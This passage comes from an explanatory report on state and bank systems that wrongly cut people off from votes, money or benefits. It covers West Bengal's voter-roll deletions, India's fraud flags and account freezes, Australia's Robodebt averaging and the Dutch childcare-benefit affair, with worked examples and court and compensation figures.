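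The tribunals did not choose at random which appeals to hear first, and results varied widely between districts. In North 24 Parganas, all 277 decisions left the voter on the roll, while in Birbhum the tribunals restored 173 people and excluded 1,091. In Murshidabad, which had the most appeals, they had decided only 595 of 748,216 by September. The true share of wrongful removals is therefore unknown, but the appeal judges left the voter on the roll in nine cases out of ten, so the original decisions were probably poor.

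By late September the tribunals had decided 126,194 appeals. At the August and September pace of under 900 a day, the remaining appeals by removed voters would take more than six years. Bar and Bench reported that the court has said all appeals should be over before the 2029 parliamentary election.

The same judges also had to hear another 1.61 million appeals, filed against people who had stayed on the list. Shrivastava (2026), in *ECI Cites Supreme Court Orders To Justify Filing Of 16.10 Lakh Appeals*, reports that the commission defended these appeals by citing the court's orders. On 23 November the court told the tribunals to put these appeals aside and hear removed voters first, starting with Kolkata, where municipal elections were due in December. It also ordered more tribunals, according to Roy, in *West Bengal SIR*. Separating the two kinds of appeal was an obvious step, but the court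 took it seven months after the state election.

The Trinamool Congress, which lost power in that election, wants new polls in 31 seats where it says removals exceeded the winning margin. The commission replies that a losing side can challenge a result only through an election petition, and that the party wrongly counts the dead and absent among the removals. In four of the seats, judicial officers removed fewer voters than the party's losing margin. The commission also lists 21 seats that the party won where those removals exceeded the margin. The list is a fair answer to the claim that large removals prove a seat was stolen, but it can't show that the removals made no difference, because nobody knows how the removed voters would have voted. The people who lost their votes also have a grievance whichever party won.

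### The judgment of 27 May 2026

A month after the state voted, the Supreme Court upheld the Special Intensive Revision. It ruled that the commission had the power to order one, that the revision was proportionate, and that the choice of acceptable documents was reasonable. Voters on the old list are presumed eligible, but the commission may still check their eligibility.

The court also ruled that removing someone from the voter list does not make that person a non-citizen. The commission can look into citizenship only to decide who belongs on the list. If it doubts a person's citizenship, it must refer the case to the central government, which should decide before the next election.

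The order under challenge concerned Bihar, where the commission had not yet introduced the tests for logical discrepancies. The judges found the procedure fair largely because the commission's guidelines promised notice, an inquiry into each doubtful case, a reasoned decision and an appeal. These are good safeguards, and the judges added that officials must not lightly disturb an existing entry. But Akhtar says he got no notice, and officers were signing thousands of notices a day. The commission now argues that the judgment also settled the challenge to West Bengal's revision. The judgment did settle whether the commission may carry out such a revision, but a ruling based on Bihar's written guidelines does little to establish whether West Bengal's officials followed theirs.

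### Rations and certificates

At a hearing on 25 August, lawyers told the Supreme Court that some removed voters could no longer get subsidised grain and that others, including a student who had earned a rank in the national medical entrance exam, had trouble obtaining certificates of residence. According to Supreme Court Observer's *West Bengal SIR*, Chief Justice Surya Kant asked the lawyers to keep to the issues before the court, but said it could observe that deletion should not have such "ripple effects".

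The state government had decided to keep paying welfare benefits to removed voters who had appealed, at least until the tribunals ruled. A senior official told The Telegraph that those who had not appealed would receive nothing under any government scheme, The Wire reported. Based on the commission's September figures, that rule could affect about 500,000 people. They had 15 days to appeal, and many may not have known that their food depended on it. Firoza Bibi, a domestic worker in Kolkata who can't read or write, appealed only because someone else wrote and uploaded the papers. She was probably removed because her voter card spells her name Firoja, a difference of one letter.

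The rule is hard to reconcile with the May judgment. If a deletion affects only a person's place on the voter list, it is no reason to stop their rations, which depend on the household's circumstances. The deletion gives the ration office no new information about whether the family is poor. An official who stops a removed voter's rations is treating the commission's doubt as proof, and that doubt may have begun with a misread numeral.

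Deletion from the voter list can keep people from applying for benefits even when nobody has refused their claims. Bibi is waiting until she is back on the list to apply for the state's monthly payment of Rs 3,000 to women. In November, Justice Joymalya Bagchi repeated that the case was about electoral rolls. But the court asked the state government to respond to the claims about rations, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026).

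## Fraud flags and frozen accounts in India's payment system

In India's payment system, a suspicion of fraud can cut people off from their money the same day. The reason for haste is better here than it was with West Bengal's voter roll, where people whom officials removed often waited months for someone to look at their cases. A thief can move stolen money through several accounts in minutes. Indians lost about Rs 225 billion to cybercrime in 2025, more than three quarters of it in investment scams, according to Home Ministry data that Gupta cites in *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It* (2026).

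The stolen money usually goes first to a "mule" account, which belongs to someone other than the fraudster. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, proposed a definition in September 2026 that covers people who pass on stolen money "knowingly or unknowingly", according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026). Under this definition, software can correctly flag an account as a mule even if its owner has done nothing dishonest.

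### From the sender's phone to the receiver's account

Suppose a woman pays a stranger Rs 5,000 through UPI. She identifies him by phone number, UPI address or QR code and enters her PIN. Her app passes the request through a partner bank to the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI. NPCI tells her bank to take the money from her account and his bank to add it to his account.

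Before a payment leaves the sender's account, her bank or app can check a government risk rating for the receiver's phone number. Her bank can also score the payment itself, for example by checking whether the amount is unusual for her, and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) offers banks a machine-learning tool that raises alerts and declines payments. After the money arrives, the receiver's bank monitors activity in his account. If the sender later realises that the receiver cheated her and complains, the police and banks trace where the money went.

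### A risk rating for phone numbers

The Department of Telecommunications launched its Financial Fraud Risk Indicator, which rates phone numbers as medium, high or very high risk, in May 2025. Within about six months, more than 1,000 banks, payment apps and payment operators had joined the platform that distributes the ratings, according to Governance Now's *DoT's cyber-fraud prevention platform gets strengthened*. They use the ratings to decline payments or show the sender a warning.

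Banks and other users also tell the department which phone numbers they suspect, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026). If those numbers feed into the rating, one bank's suspicion could look like independent evidence to another.

In September 2026 the department said the indicator had helped to prevent more than Rs 50 billion in suspected losses in 15 months, including Rs 6.6 billion in the first six (Governance Now, *₹5,000 crore saved from suspected financial fraud*, 2026). The monthly average rose from about Rs 1.1 billion in those six months to Rs 4.8 billion in the next nine. But the figures are based on banks' reports of payments they declined or flagged. Like the government's savings from deleted ration cards, they can include mistakes, because a declined payment to an honest plumber also keeps money in the sender's account.

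A wrongly declined payment does little harm to the sender, who sees it immediately and can pay in cash. The recipient, such as a plumber, may be worse off, because he could lose several customers before he suspects that his phone number is the problem.

### MuleHunter.AI and the rarity of mules

The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, a subsidiary of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), built MuleHunter.AI, a machine-learning model that looks for mule accounts. The RBI announced the model in December 2024 after a pilot at two large state-owned banks showed "promising results", according to Outlook Business' *RBI Introduces AI to Curb Financial Frauds*. Models of this kind look for patterns such as a dormant account that suddenly receives money from many strangers and sends it on within minutes. Petkar (2025) reported in *RBI's MuleHunter to be expanded to 15-20 more banks* that by August 2025 the RBI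 planned to add 15 to 20 more banks in two months.

Such a model faces the base-rate problem in an extreme form. Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 1,000 is a mule, and a detector catches 90% of mules and wrongly flags 1% of other accounts. Among a million accounts:

- It flags 900 of the 1,000 mules.
- It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 genuine accounts.
- It is therefore right about 900 of the 10,890 accounts it flags, or 8%.

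To be right half the time while still catching 900 mules, it could wrongly flag no more than about one genuine account in 1,100.

Those rates are invented, and MuleHunter probably flags a far smaller share of genuine accounts. The RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, said the tool was detecting 20,000 mule accounts a month, according to EaseMoney. That would be 240,000 a year, equal to 0.04% of the number of Jan Dhan accounts alone. But even if the tool flags few accounts, a large share of those flags can be mistakes. Malhotra said it had a good success rate, but EaseMoney's report doesn't give the figure.

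Mahiti Adhikar (2025) reported that the RBI refused an information request for the number of accounts that MuleHunter had identified or that banks had acted on. The RBI said that it held the data in confidence for the banks and that disclosure could harm their competitive interests. That might justify withholding each bank's figures, but a national total and error rate would reveal very little about any one bank.

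In May 2026 the innovation hub agreed to feed the Home Ministry's registry of suspects into the detection system, according to The Hitavada's *MoU signed to curb mule accounts* (2026). By June the registry had supplied banks with records of 3.29 million suspected mule accounts, according to a press count that Gupta cites. The added data should help the system find criminals who use several banks. But if the registry includes shopkeepers who unknowingly sold goods to fraudsters, and the model treats every entry as a proven mule, it will learn to flag similar shopkeepers.

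### From a score to a frozen account

What a flag costs the customer depends on what a bank, an app or the police do next.

| Step | What the customer loses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Nothing yet | Software at a bank, NPCI or the telecom department |
| Declined payment | One transfer | The sender's bank or payment app |
| Held sum | Use of one amount | The receiver's bank, on police instructions or its own suspicion |
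| Frozen account | Use of the whole balance | The receiver's bank, on police or court instructions or its own suspicion |

Banks and courts call a held sum a "lien". The account holder can still use the account, but not the disputed amount (The Siasat Daily, *Probe agencies can’t freeze bank accounts involved in cyber fraud transactions*).

In November 2024 a nursery owner in Faridabad, near Delhi, sold a plant and a flower pot to a stranger for Rs 150. The stranger's UPI payment led to a freeze of more than a year on the owner's account, although nobody had accused him of anything, according to The Mainstream's *High Court ruling offers relief to small traders* (2026). He got the account back only by going to the High Court.

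AI doesn't appear to be responsible for freezes like this one. They start when a fraud victim complains to the police. The Home Ministry's Citizen Financial Cyber Fraud Reporting and Management System, which connects police forces and banks, then follows the money from account to account and marks what it can trace. It can do this with a record of transfers and some subtraction, without a model to judge whether a recipient looks suspicious. In many of the cases that reached the High Courts, police had then told banks to freeze the whole account.

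Tracing reaches innocent people because stolen money soon mixes with ordinary spending. If each account passed money to three new ones, a trail that began with one account would include 19,683 accounts at the tenth layer alone. In *Problem With CFCFRMS*, Vikram Singh Kushwaha (2026), a lawyer who represents account holders, describes an architecture firm in Kochi whose bank put a hold on more than Rs 1.35 million. Kushwaha writes that the marked transactions were in the ninth and tenth layers. One was an advance from a genuine client, and the other was a transfer from the firm's own account.

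A man in Gujarat made the complaint, and police in Mumbai, more than 1,000 kilometres from Kochi, issued the instruction. The bank would not share the order, and the police did not answer calls or emails. Kushwaha says thousands of unsuspecting people lose access to their accounts every day, but gives no source for the number. He also represents people in this position, so his cases are better evidence of how a hold goes wrong than of how often this happens.

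### The High Courts disagree about police powers

Section 106 of India's criminal procedure code lets police seize property that they suspect is stolen or connected with a crime. Section 107 lets a magistrate order the attachment of the proceeds of crime. Police had been using Section 106 to freeze accounts without going to a magistrate.

The High Courts in Kerala, Bombay and Delhi have held that they can't. In a January 2026 ruling concerning the jeweller Malabar Gold, the Delhi High Court held that a customer's possible crimes were not enough to justify freezing the seller's accounts, according to SCC Online (2026). The court added that account holders were "at the very least" entitled to know the reasons. SCC Online reported that the Bombay court set aside police freezes on petitioners' accounts that had allegedly received part of the stolen money.

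The Allahabad High Court took a different view in April 2026, holding that police can use Section 106 to freeze money in a bank account, but only the sum they suspect, according to Verdictum's *Police Cannot Freeze Entire Bank Account* (2026). Supreme Today's *Frozen Assets Unthawed* adds that police need not warn the account holder first. The Supreme Court's August directions on cyber fraud do not settle this disagreement.

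Allahabad's rule is more practical in the first few hours. If police had to find a magistrate or warn the account holder first, the money would often be gone before they could act. Holding only the disputed sum also limits the harm from a mistake. The nursery owner could probably have managed without Rs 150, but not without the money he used for stock and rent. After the first few hours, Delhi's approach protects account holders better, because an outside judge has to approve a restriction that police might otherwise forget about. A short police hold on the disputed sum, followed by a magistrate's review, would combine the two approaches.

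The Kerala High Court (2026) has told banks to limit a hold to the amount that police specify, unless the bank itself finds the account suspicious. In that case, the bank can freeze the account without notice but must then give the customer its reasons in writing, according to Chambers' *Financial Crime 2026* (2026).

### New rules on notice and release

The Home Ministry issued a procedure for account freezes in police-led cases on 2 January 2026. Whole accounts had routinely been frozen over disputes as small as Rs 10, according to Kushwaha. The procedure limits a hold to the disputed sum and makes a full freeze the exception. A senior district police officer hears complaints first, and a complaint still unanswered after 15 days automatically goes to a higher level. Banks must release the money after 90 days unless a court has ordered them to keep it, although Kushwaha reads that limit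 as applying only to disputes below Rs 50,000.

He also identifies gaps in the procedure. Nobody has to tell account holders about the hold, so they usually discover it when a payment fails. People in one state still have to persuade police in another. The procedure is an administrative instruction without the force of a statute, and banks have tended to obey whatever the police send them. In August the Supreme Court told every state to get the complaints system working, and by then it covered 123,590 branches of 69 banks, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court issues directions to curb digital arrest scams*. The Pioneer's *SC issues nationwide directions to tackle digital fraud* (2026) reports that account holders can still go to court, even after using the complaints system.

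The Supreme Court also ordered the RBI to write a procedure for banks. The RBI published the final version on 27 November 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027 unless a bank adopts it earlier. Webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A senior person at the bank approves the hold, and the bank avoids "mechanical" freezes of whole accounts.
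2. The bank tells the customer why, how to get the hold removed and whom to contact. It does this promptly by digital message, or by the end of the next working day if it uses another method.
3. The customer has seven days to explain.
4. The bank decides within seven days of receiving the explanation. It either releases the money or reports the case to the police.
5. If no authority orders the hold to continue within 30 days of that report, the bank releases the money on the 31st day.

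A customer whose case used all of this time would wait about six and a half weeks. The September draft would have allowed 60 days and given customers 20 days to explain. The final version is therefore faster, but harder on someone who needs time to find receipts or get help reading the message. If they miss the deadline, the bank reports them to the police.

The release on day 31 also depends on the bank being satisfied with its own further checks on the account. A cautious bank could therefore keep holding the money even if the police never reply. Gupta doubts that small co-operative banks have the staff to use these powers fairly because, unlike large banks, they can't run a fraud desk day and night.

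These rules are a clear improvement for customers flagged by a bank's own software. But they appear to cover only holds that banks start themselves, so they would have done little for the nursery owner, whose trouble began with a police investigation. The RBI also tells banks to minimise wrong flags and keep records of holds for five years. It could use those records to calculate and publish how often each bank held money and then released it.

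### What fraud victims get back

Fraud victims have a strong claim to a fast system. In the "digital arrest" scam, callers pose as police and frighten people into paying. In one such case, federal investigators found 238 victims, 67 accounts that had received money directly from them, and transactions worth about Rs 800 million, according to Bar and Bench. Complaints about the scam fell from 123,672 in 2024 to 58,249 in 2025, and to 16,377 in the first half of 2026. Account holds may have contributed to the fall, but so may public warnings and arrests.

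A hold helps a victim only if the money comes back. By August 2026, authorities had returned Rs 180.5 million in 36,290 cases, an average of about Rs 5,000. The total is less than 0.1% of the Rs 225 billion Indians lost to fraud in 2025, though the comparison is rough because the periods differ and the online system for returning money was new. According to Free Press Journal, that system works only for victims who complained through the official helpline or portal and whose money a bank held before the thief withdrew it. With so little money returned, the scale of fraud alone can't justify the losses of innocent account holders.

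Some protections avoid this conflict by acting on the sender's side, without restricting the recipient's account. In November 2026 the RBI proposed a "Stop Switch" that would let customers block money from leaving their own accounts. Customers could also name a trusted person to approve large transfers, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly* (2026).

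Another option is to compensate fraud victims. The RBI's June 2026 rules for payments banks, which take deposits but don't lend, create a fund for fraud losses of up to Rs 50,000, according to RegAlert's *Reserve Bank of India (Payments Banks* (2026). The RBI, the victim's bank and the receiving bank all contribute. Having to contribute gives the receiving bank a reason to catch mules, but also to flag too many people, since neither new procedure appears to make a bank pay for a wrongful hold.

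### Wages sent to the wrong account

People who aren't suspected of anything can also lose track of their money. The government sends many benefits through the Aadhaar Payment Bridge, which uses the recipient's Aadhaar number in place of a bank account number. NPCI keeps a table that lists one bank for each Aadhaar number, normally the last bank to link it. The money goes to that bank, which credits the account it has linked to the number. The lookup uses no AI, and it works well for people who change banks and want their benefits sent to the new one.

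Paying benefits into the bank account linked to a person's Aadhaar number works badly when the link changes without the person's knowledge. In 2017 Airtel Payments Bank opened accounts for mobile customers who were verifying their SIM cards with Aadhaar, and many of them said they had never agreed to an account. About Rs 1.9 billion in cooking-gas subsidies went into these accounts. UIDAI suspended the company's permission to verify customers through Aadhaar, and the bank agreed to return the money. A clerk can cause a worse error by linking a worker's Aadhaar number to a stranger's account.

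India's rural jobs programme made Aadhaar-based payment compulsory for wages in January 2024. A worker whose wages are missing must first check whether the programme recorded a payment. If it did, she can look up which bank her Aadhaar number is linked to, on UIDAI's website or by phone, and ask that bank to identify the account. Finding an unfamiliar account in her own name may solve the problem. If the account belongs to someone else, she can't see its statements, and the bank has to correct the link and try to recover her wages. The programme's records show a successful payment, so officials who look only at failed transactions will not find her case.

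## Wrongful benefit debts in Australia and the Netherlands

The Australian and Dutch governments used their records to demand benefit money back from people who often owed little or nothing. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic. The Dutch tax office used a trained model to pick some of the parents it checked, but a rule about repayment caused most of the financial harm. Courts in the two countries rejected these practices five weeks apart in late 2019, after years of warnings from lawyers and officials.

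### How averaging created debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, while employers told the tax office what each person had earned over the year. Robodebt compared the two figures. If they differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the software spread the yearly total evenly over 26 fortnights and recalculated the benefits from that.

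Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports that she earns nothing while on benefits. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| Per fortnight | First half, in work | Second half, on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
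| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$100 |
| False overpayment | none | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false overpayment adds up to A$5,850. She received exactly what the law allowed and owes nothing.

Averaging could also miss real overpayments. Under the same rule, a man who earned A$200 every second fortnight and reported none of it would have received A$50 too much each time. His average of A$100 would be within the allowance, so the software would find no debt.

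Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote a report for the later public inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students are especially unlikely to, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017, and recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter.

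A mismatch between the two records was still a reasonable ground for asking questions, since some people do under-report their earnings. Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch as a lead and could get pay records from the employer. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt. The scheme began in 2015 but covered payments back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to a summary by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Some people therefore needed payslips more than five years old, perhaps from a business that had since closed. Someone who had moved and never saw the letter could end up with a debt for not replying.

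### Warnings the government ignored

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, saw the legal problem before the scheme began. Throughout January and February 2015, it told the department that ran Centrelink that averaging might require a change in the law, according to the law journal LSJ. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed a document on 20 February that mentioned the possible need for new legislation. But the proposal to cabinet did not disclose that the scheme would use averaging, and the Royal Commission found the proposal misleading.

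People who challenged their debts could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members began to rule in 2017 that averaged income did not prove a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that many first-tier tribunal decisions rejected averaging, but the scheme continued until 2019. The agency did not appeal these decisions. It corrected the debt of the person who had won and went on averaging everyone else's income. An appeal would have risked a public ruling against the whole scheme, whereas the tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions on benefits, so other people with the same kind of debt usually could not know that someone had already won.

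The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also reported on the scheme in 2017. The Ombudsman criticised how Centrelink treated people but did not say that averaging was unlawful. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigators. It also made "damning comments" about the Ombudsman's office and the Information Commissioner's, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). The investigators relied heavily on the department for the documents they needed to judge it, but they could have asked for a clear legal answer on averaging.

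A court finally ruled in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a Melbourne woman helped by Victoria's legal aid service. Centrelink had claimed that she owed about A$2,750, and the government had taken her tax refund towards it. After she sued, officials obtained her actual pay details, which they could have done from the start, and found that she owed A$1.48. The government conceded the case, and in November 2019 the Federal Court declared her debt unlawful because averaging her income could not establish that she owed anything.

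### What Robodebt's victims received

The law firm Gordon Legal brought a class action in the same month. The government settled it a year later, but lawyers reopened the settlement in 2024, after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence of what officials knew. The parties reached a second settlement in September 2025.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| A$1.73 billion | Unlawful debts, whether or not anyone paid them |
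| A$751 million | Refunds to people who had paid |
| A$112 million | Interest under the first settlement |
| A$475 million | Further compensation under the second settlement |

The first figure comes from Mortgage Business, which says the government raised those debts against more than 400,000 people. The refund and interest figures come from a timeline in The Conversation. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered the money from 381,000 people, so the average refund was a little under A$2,000. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims, presumably because it uses a broader definition.

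RNZ (2025) put the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. Reaching that figure seems to require including legal and administrative costs and nearly A$1 billion of unpaid debts that the government cancelled. The refunds, interest and compensation add up to about A$1.34 billion, more than half of which was money the victims had themselves paid.

The Attorney-General's Department says the first settlement consisted of repayments and interest. Interest compensates people for waiting for their money, but not for distress or months of calls from debt collectors. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

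On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved the second settlement, which compensates people for harm, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will start to receive money in mid-2028, up to 12 years after they received their debts. Only people who registered by 15 May 2026 are eligible, although the scheme had found them without their having to apply.

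### Which reforms Australia has made

Commissioner Catherine Holmes published the Royal Commission's report in July 2023. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she called income averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" and said she was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. According to SBS, she thought a compensation scheme would be too complex to set up and suggested raising benefit payments instead. Welfare groups welcomed the idea, but one said victims still needed compensation.

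The Australian government accepted, at least in principle, 56 of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023). It rejected the one that would have stopped departments from keeping a document secret merely because they had labelled it a cabinet document. The rejection matters because a misleading cabinet proposal helped to start the scheme.

The clearest reform is the new Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. Its founding law requires it to publish decisions that settle significant points of law. If the old tribunal had published its 2017 rulings on averaging, thousands of people could have cited them. The same law revived the Administrative Review Council, a body of experts that monitors how the government makes and reviews decisions.

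Reform of automated decision-making has been slower. The Commission wanted departments to explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to challenge them, and open the underlying rules to independent experts. It also wanted a body empowered to audit the systems. The government consulted on a legal framework from late 2024 but had not passed one by the second settlement. Publishing the rules would have worked particularly well against Robodebt, because anyone who has had a casual job can see that dividing a year's pay by 26 does not show what a person earned in a given fortnight.

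The government had also not restored the six-year limit on recovering benefit debts, which parliament abolished in 2016. The Commission said there was no reason to treat people who had received benefits differently from other debtors. A time limit would have reduced the harm from averaging, since false debts are hardest to disprove when the evidence is old.

### The Dutch rule on full repayment

Dutch childcare benefit pays part of a family's childcare bill, and poorer families get more. Parents pay the rest. The tax office pays the benefit in advance and checks the details later. For years, if parents could not prove that they had paid their whole share, the tax office could cancel their benefit for the entire year and demand all of it back. Other small faults, such as a missing signature, could have the same result.

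Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers €10,000. A mother has to pay the other €2,000 but has proof of paying only €1,500. Under the strict rule, she must repay the full €10,000. Under a proportional rule, she has accounted for €11,500 of the €12,000, or nearly 96%, so she keeps that share of the benefit and repays about €417, a twenty-fourth of what she owes under the strict rule.

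The state had a reason to insist on proof that parents had paid their share. Some childminding agencies had offered parents "free" care, charged the state inflated amounts and lived off the benefit. A parent who has to pay part of the bill has a reason to notice if it is too high. This justifies asking for proof of payment and recovering money that parents weren't entitled to, but not taking €10,000 from someone over a missing €500.

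The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the strict rule for years because it read the law as leaving the tax office no choice. On 23 October 2019 it began allowing proportional repayment, although parliament hadn't changed the relevant law. Judges and officials were therefore partly responsible for the harsh outcome, because they had chosen a strict reading when a milder one was available. In 2021 the court published a review of its own rulings and admitted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

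The tax office made these debts harder to repay by refusing a normal payment plan to parents it labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. A family that had lost its benefit might therefore have to find tens of thousands of euros quickly.

### How the tax office chose families to check

From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a risk classification model trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The model gave each new application a risk score, and officials checked the ones with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's study of the affair, the officials were not told why an application had scored highly, so they had no particular question to ask the family.

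One of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that using this was unlawful and discriminatory, because the tax office didn't need to know it for that purpose. Foreign residents can be entitled to childcare benefit if they are living in the country legally. The tax office stopped using this input in October 2018.

The model estimated how likely an application was to contain an error, but many errors were not fraud. A parent who struggled with Dutch forms might be more likely to make a mistake but no more likely to cheat. The model could have predicted errors quite accurately and still directed investigators towards honest immigrant families.

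The tax office also chose whom to investigate in other ways. After news in 2013 that criminals had brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits, a special team began investigating childminding agencies. If the team suspected an agency, it could stop the benefits of every family that used that agency. The team assumed that about 80% of the parents were guilty, which turned out to be badly wrong. By the formula at the start of this reference, stopping every family's benefits on that assumption makes sense only if wrongly stopping one family's benefit is less than four times as bad as wrongly paying another. Even if the 80% figure had been right, the team would have knowingly punished innocent people, because about one in five of the families would have been innocent.

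The five criteria that the government now uses to recognise unfair treatment give a good idea of how these investigations worked. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to the Dutch parliament, lists them:

- officials stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case
- they demanded too wide a range of documents
- they ran a "zero tolerance" investigation
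- they did not ask for information they could see was missing
- they refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity

None of these requires a machine.

### Harm from the model and harm from the law

The model affected which families were investigated, and the repayment rule determined how much they owed for a mistake. If the tax office had chosen families to investigate at random, the mother in the example would still have owed €10,000 once officials found the missing €500. If it had kept the model but recovered money proportionally, she would have owed €417, though the model would still have treated foreign citizens unfairly.

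The two also made each other worse, because immigrant families faced more checks and then lost their whole benefit for mistakes that were probably just as common among other families but less often discovered.

Nobody has established how many victims came to the tax office's attention through the model and how many through investigations of agencies, so the affair is weak evidence of how much financial harm the model alone caused. The regulator's findings are still strong evidence that the model discriminated. A fairer model, such as the one Amsterdam later tried to build for welfare checks, would not have helped much while the repayment rule remained in force.

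### Who uncovered the Dutch affair

The lawyer Eva González Pérez represented families in Eindhoven who had lost their benefits because of the childminding agency they used. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman found that the tax office had treated 232 of these families with disproportionate harshness, and recommended compensation. Earlier that year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax office, had written a memo saying that the office was acting wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not act on it, and the public did not learn of it until 2020.

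Reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws traced the practice beyond Eindhoven. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents from ministers, who often answered late or incompletely. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Unprecedented Injustice* that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, but his party won the election two months later and he remained prime minister.

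The privacy regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million in December 2021 for its unlawful use of nationality data. In April 2022 it fined the office another €3.7 million for a blacklist of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters, many of whom had nothing to do with childcare benefit. The fines publicly established that the tax office had broken the law, but the money went from one part of the state to another and none of it went to the victims.

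In 2026 it emerged that the finance ministry held a "data vault" of sensitive documents that it had not shared with a later parliamentary inquiry. Palmen, now the minister responsible for compensating parents, acknowledged in NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* that this should have come out sooner. An independent investigation is under way.

### Compensating the parents

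About 70,000 people have applied for compensation, and the government has recognised some 44,000 of them as victims. Each gets at least €30,000. In *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), its answers to questions from parliament, the government says about 60% of victims received exactly that amount after a full assessment, and the average was about €40,400. Nearly 1,900 parents received more than €90,000.

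The whole operation had cost €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government expects it to cost up to €11.6 billion in total. Only about €1.7 billion of the €6.9 billion went to this basic compensation. The rest paid for running the operation and for other help, such as clearing parents' debts.

The compensation scheme seems to have turned away real victims and paid people who weren't victims. A quick first check failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted, about a third of all recognised victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that at least 20,000 parents had been wrongly recognised as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarised NRC's findings, including that senior officials and politicians had ignored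 internal warnings and that real victims had waited longer as a result.

If NRC is right, close to half of the recognised parents should not have qualified, and they received at least €600 million in total, at €30,000 each. Some of them may be among the 14,805 parents who failed the first check, so the check may have been less faulty than it looks.

Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete in her July letter. The dispute is largely about parents who lost their benefit for not answering letters. The government has recognised some of them because it couldn't prove that the tax office had sent the letters. There are records of what the office sent, but Palmen argues that they show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied. Parents could also qualify for several reasons at once.

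This is a good reason not to treat the records as proof against any particular parent, but it doesn't show that NRC's number is wrong. Reassessing a random sample of a few hundred cases would give a reasonable estimate. Palmen has ruled out reassessing everyone because it would delay the operation and alarm parents, after the government promised them they could keep the money. A sample would carry some of the same risk, since each assessment depends on hearing the parent's story, but the government could promise participants that nothing they said would affect their compensation.

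Given what the state had done to these families, it was reasonable to accept more wrongful payments to miss fewer victims. But the policy costs money, and it can also lengthen the wait for families who lost their homes, because every extra claimant can claim for further damage and join the same queue.

That queue is long. By the end of 2025, courts had issued 17,937 orders requiring the compensation agency to decide a case by a fixed date, and the agency had missed the deadline in 14,083 of them (79%). Parents can collect a penalty for a missed deadline, but the Council of State ruled in June 2026 that penalties no longer work as an incentive.

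More than 20,000 parents had claimed for further damage by June 2026, and the government expects a total of about 26,000 claims. Four in five parents choosing between the two main routes prefer a foundation that hears their story in person over a faster online service, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The foundation completes about 300 claims a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. At its current pace, it would need two years to complete the 7,250 claims it had in July. Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported in October that the government was not expected to meet the target, although Palmen was still aiming for it. A year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie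 sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

### Discovery, proof and repayment compared

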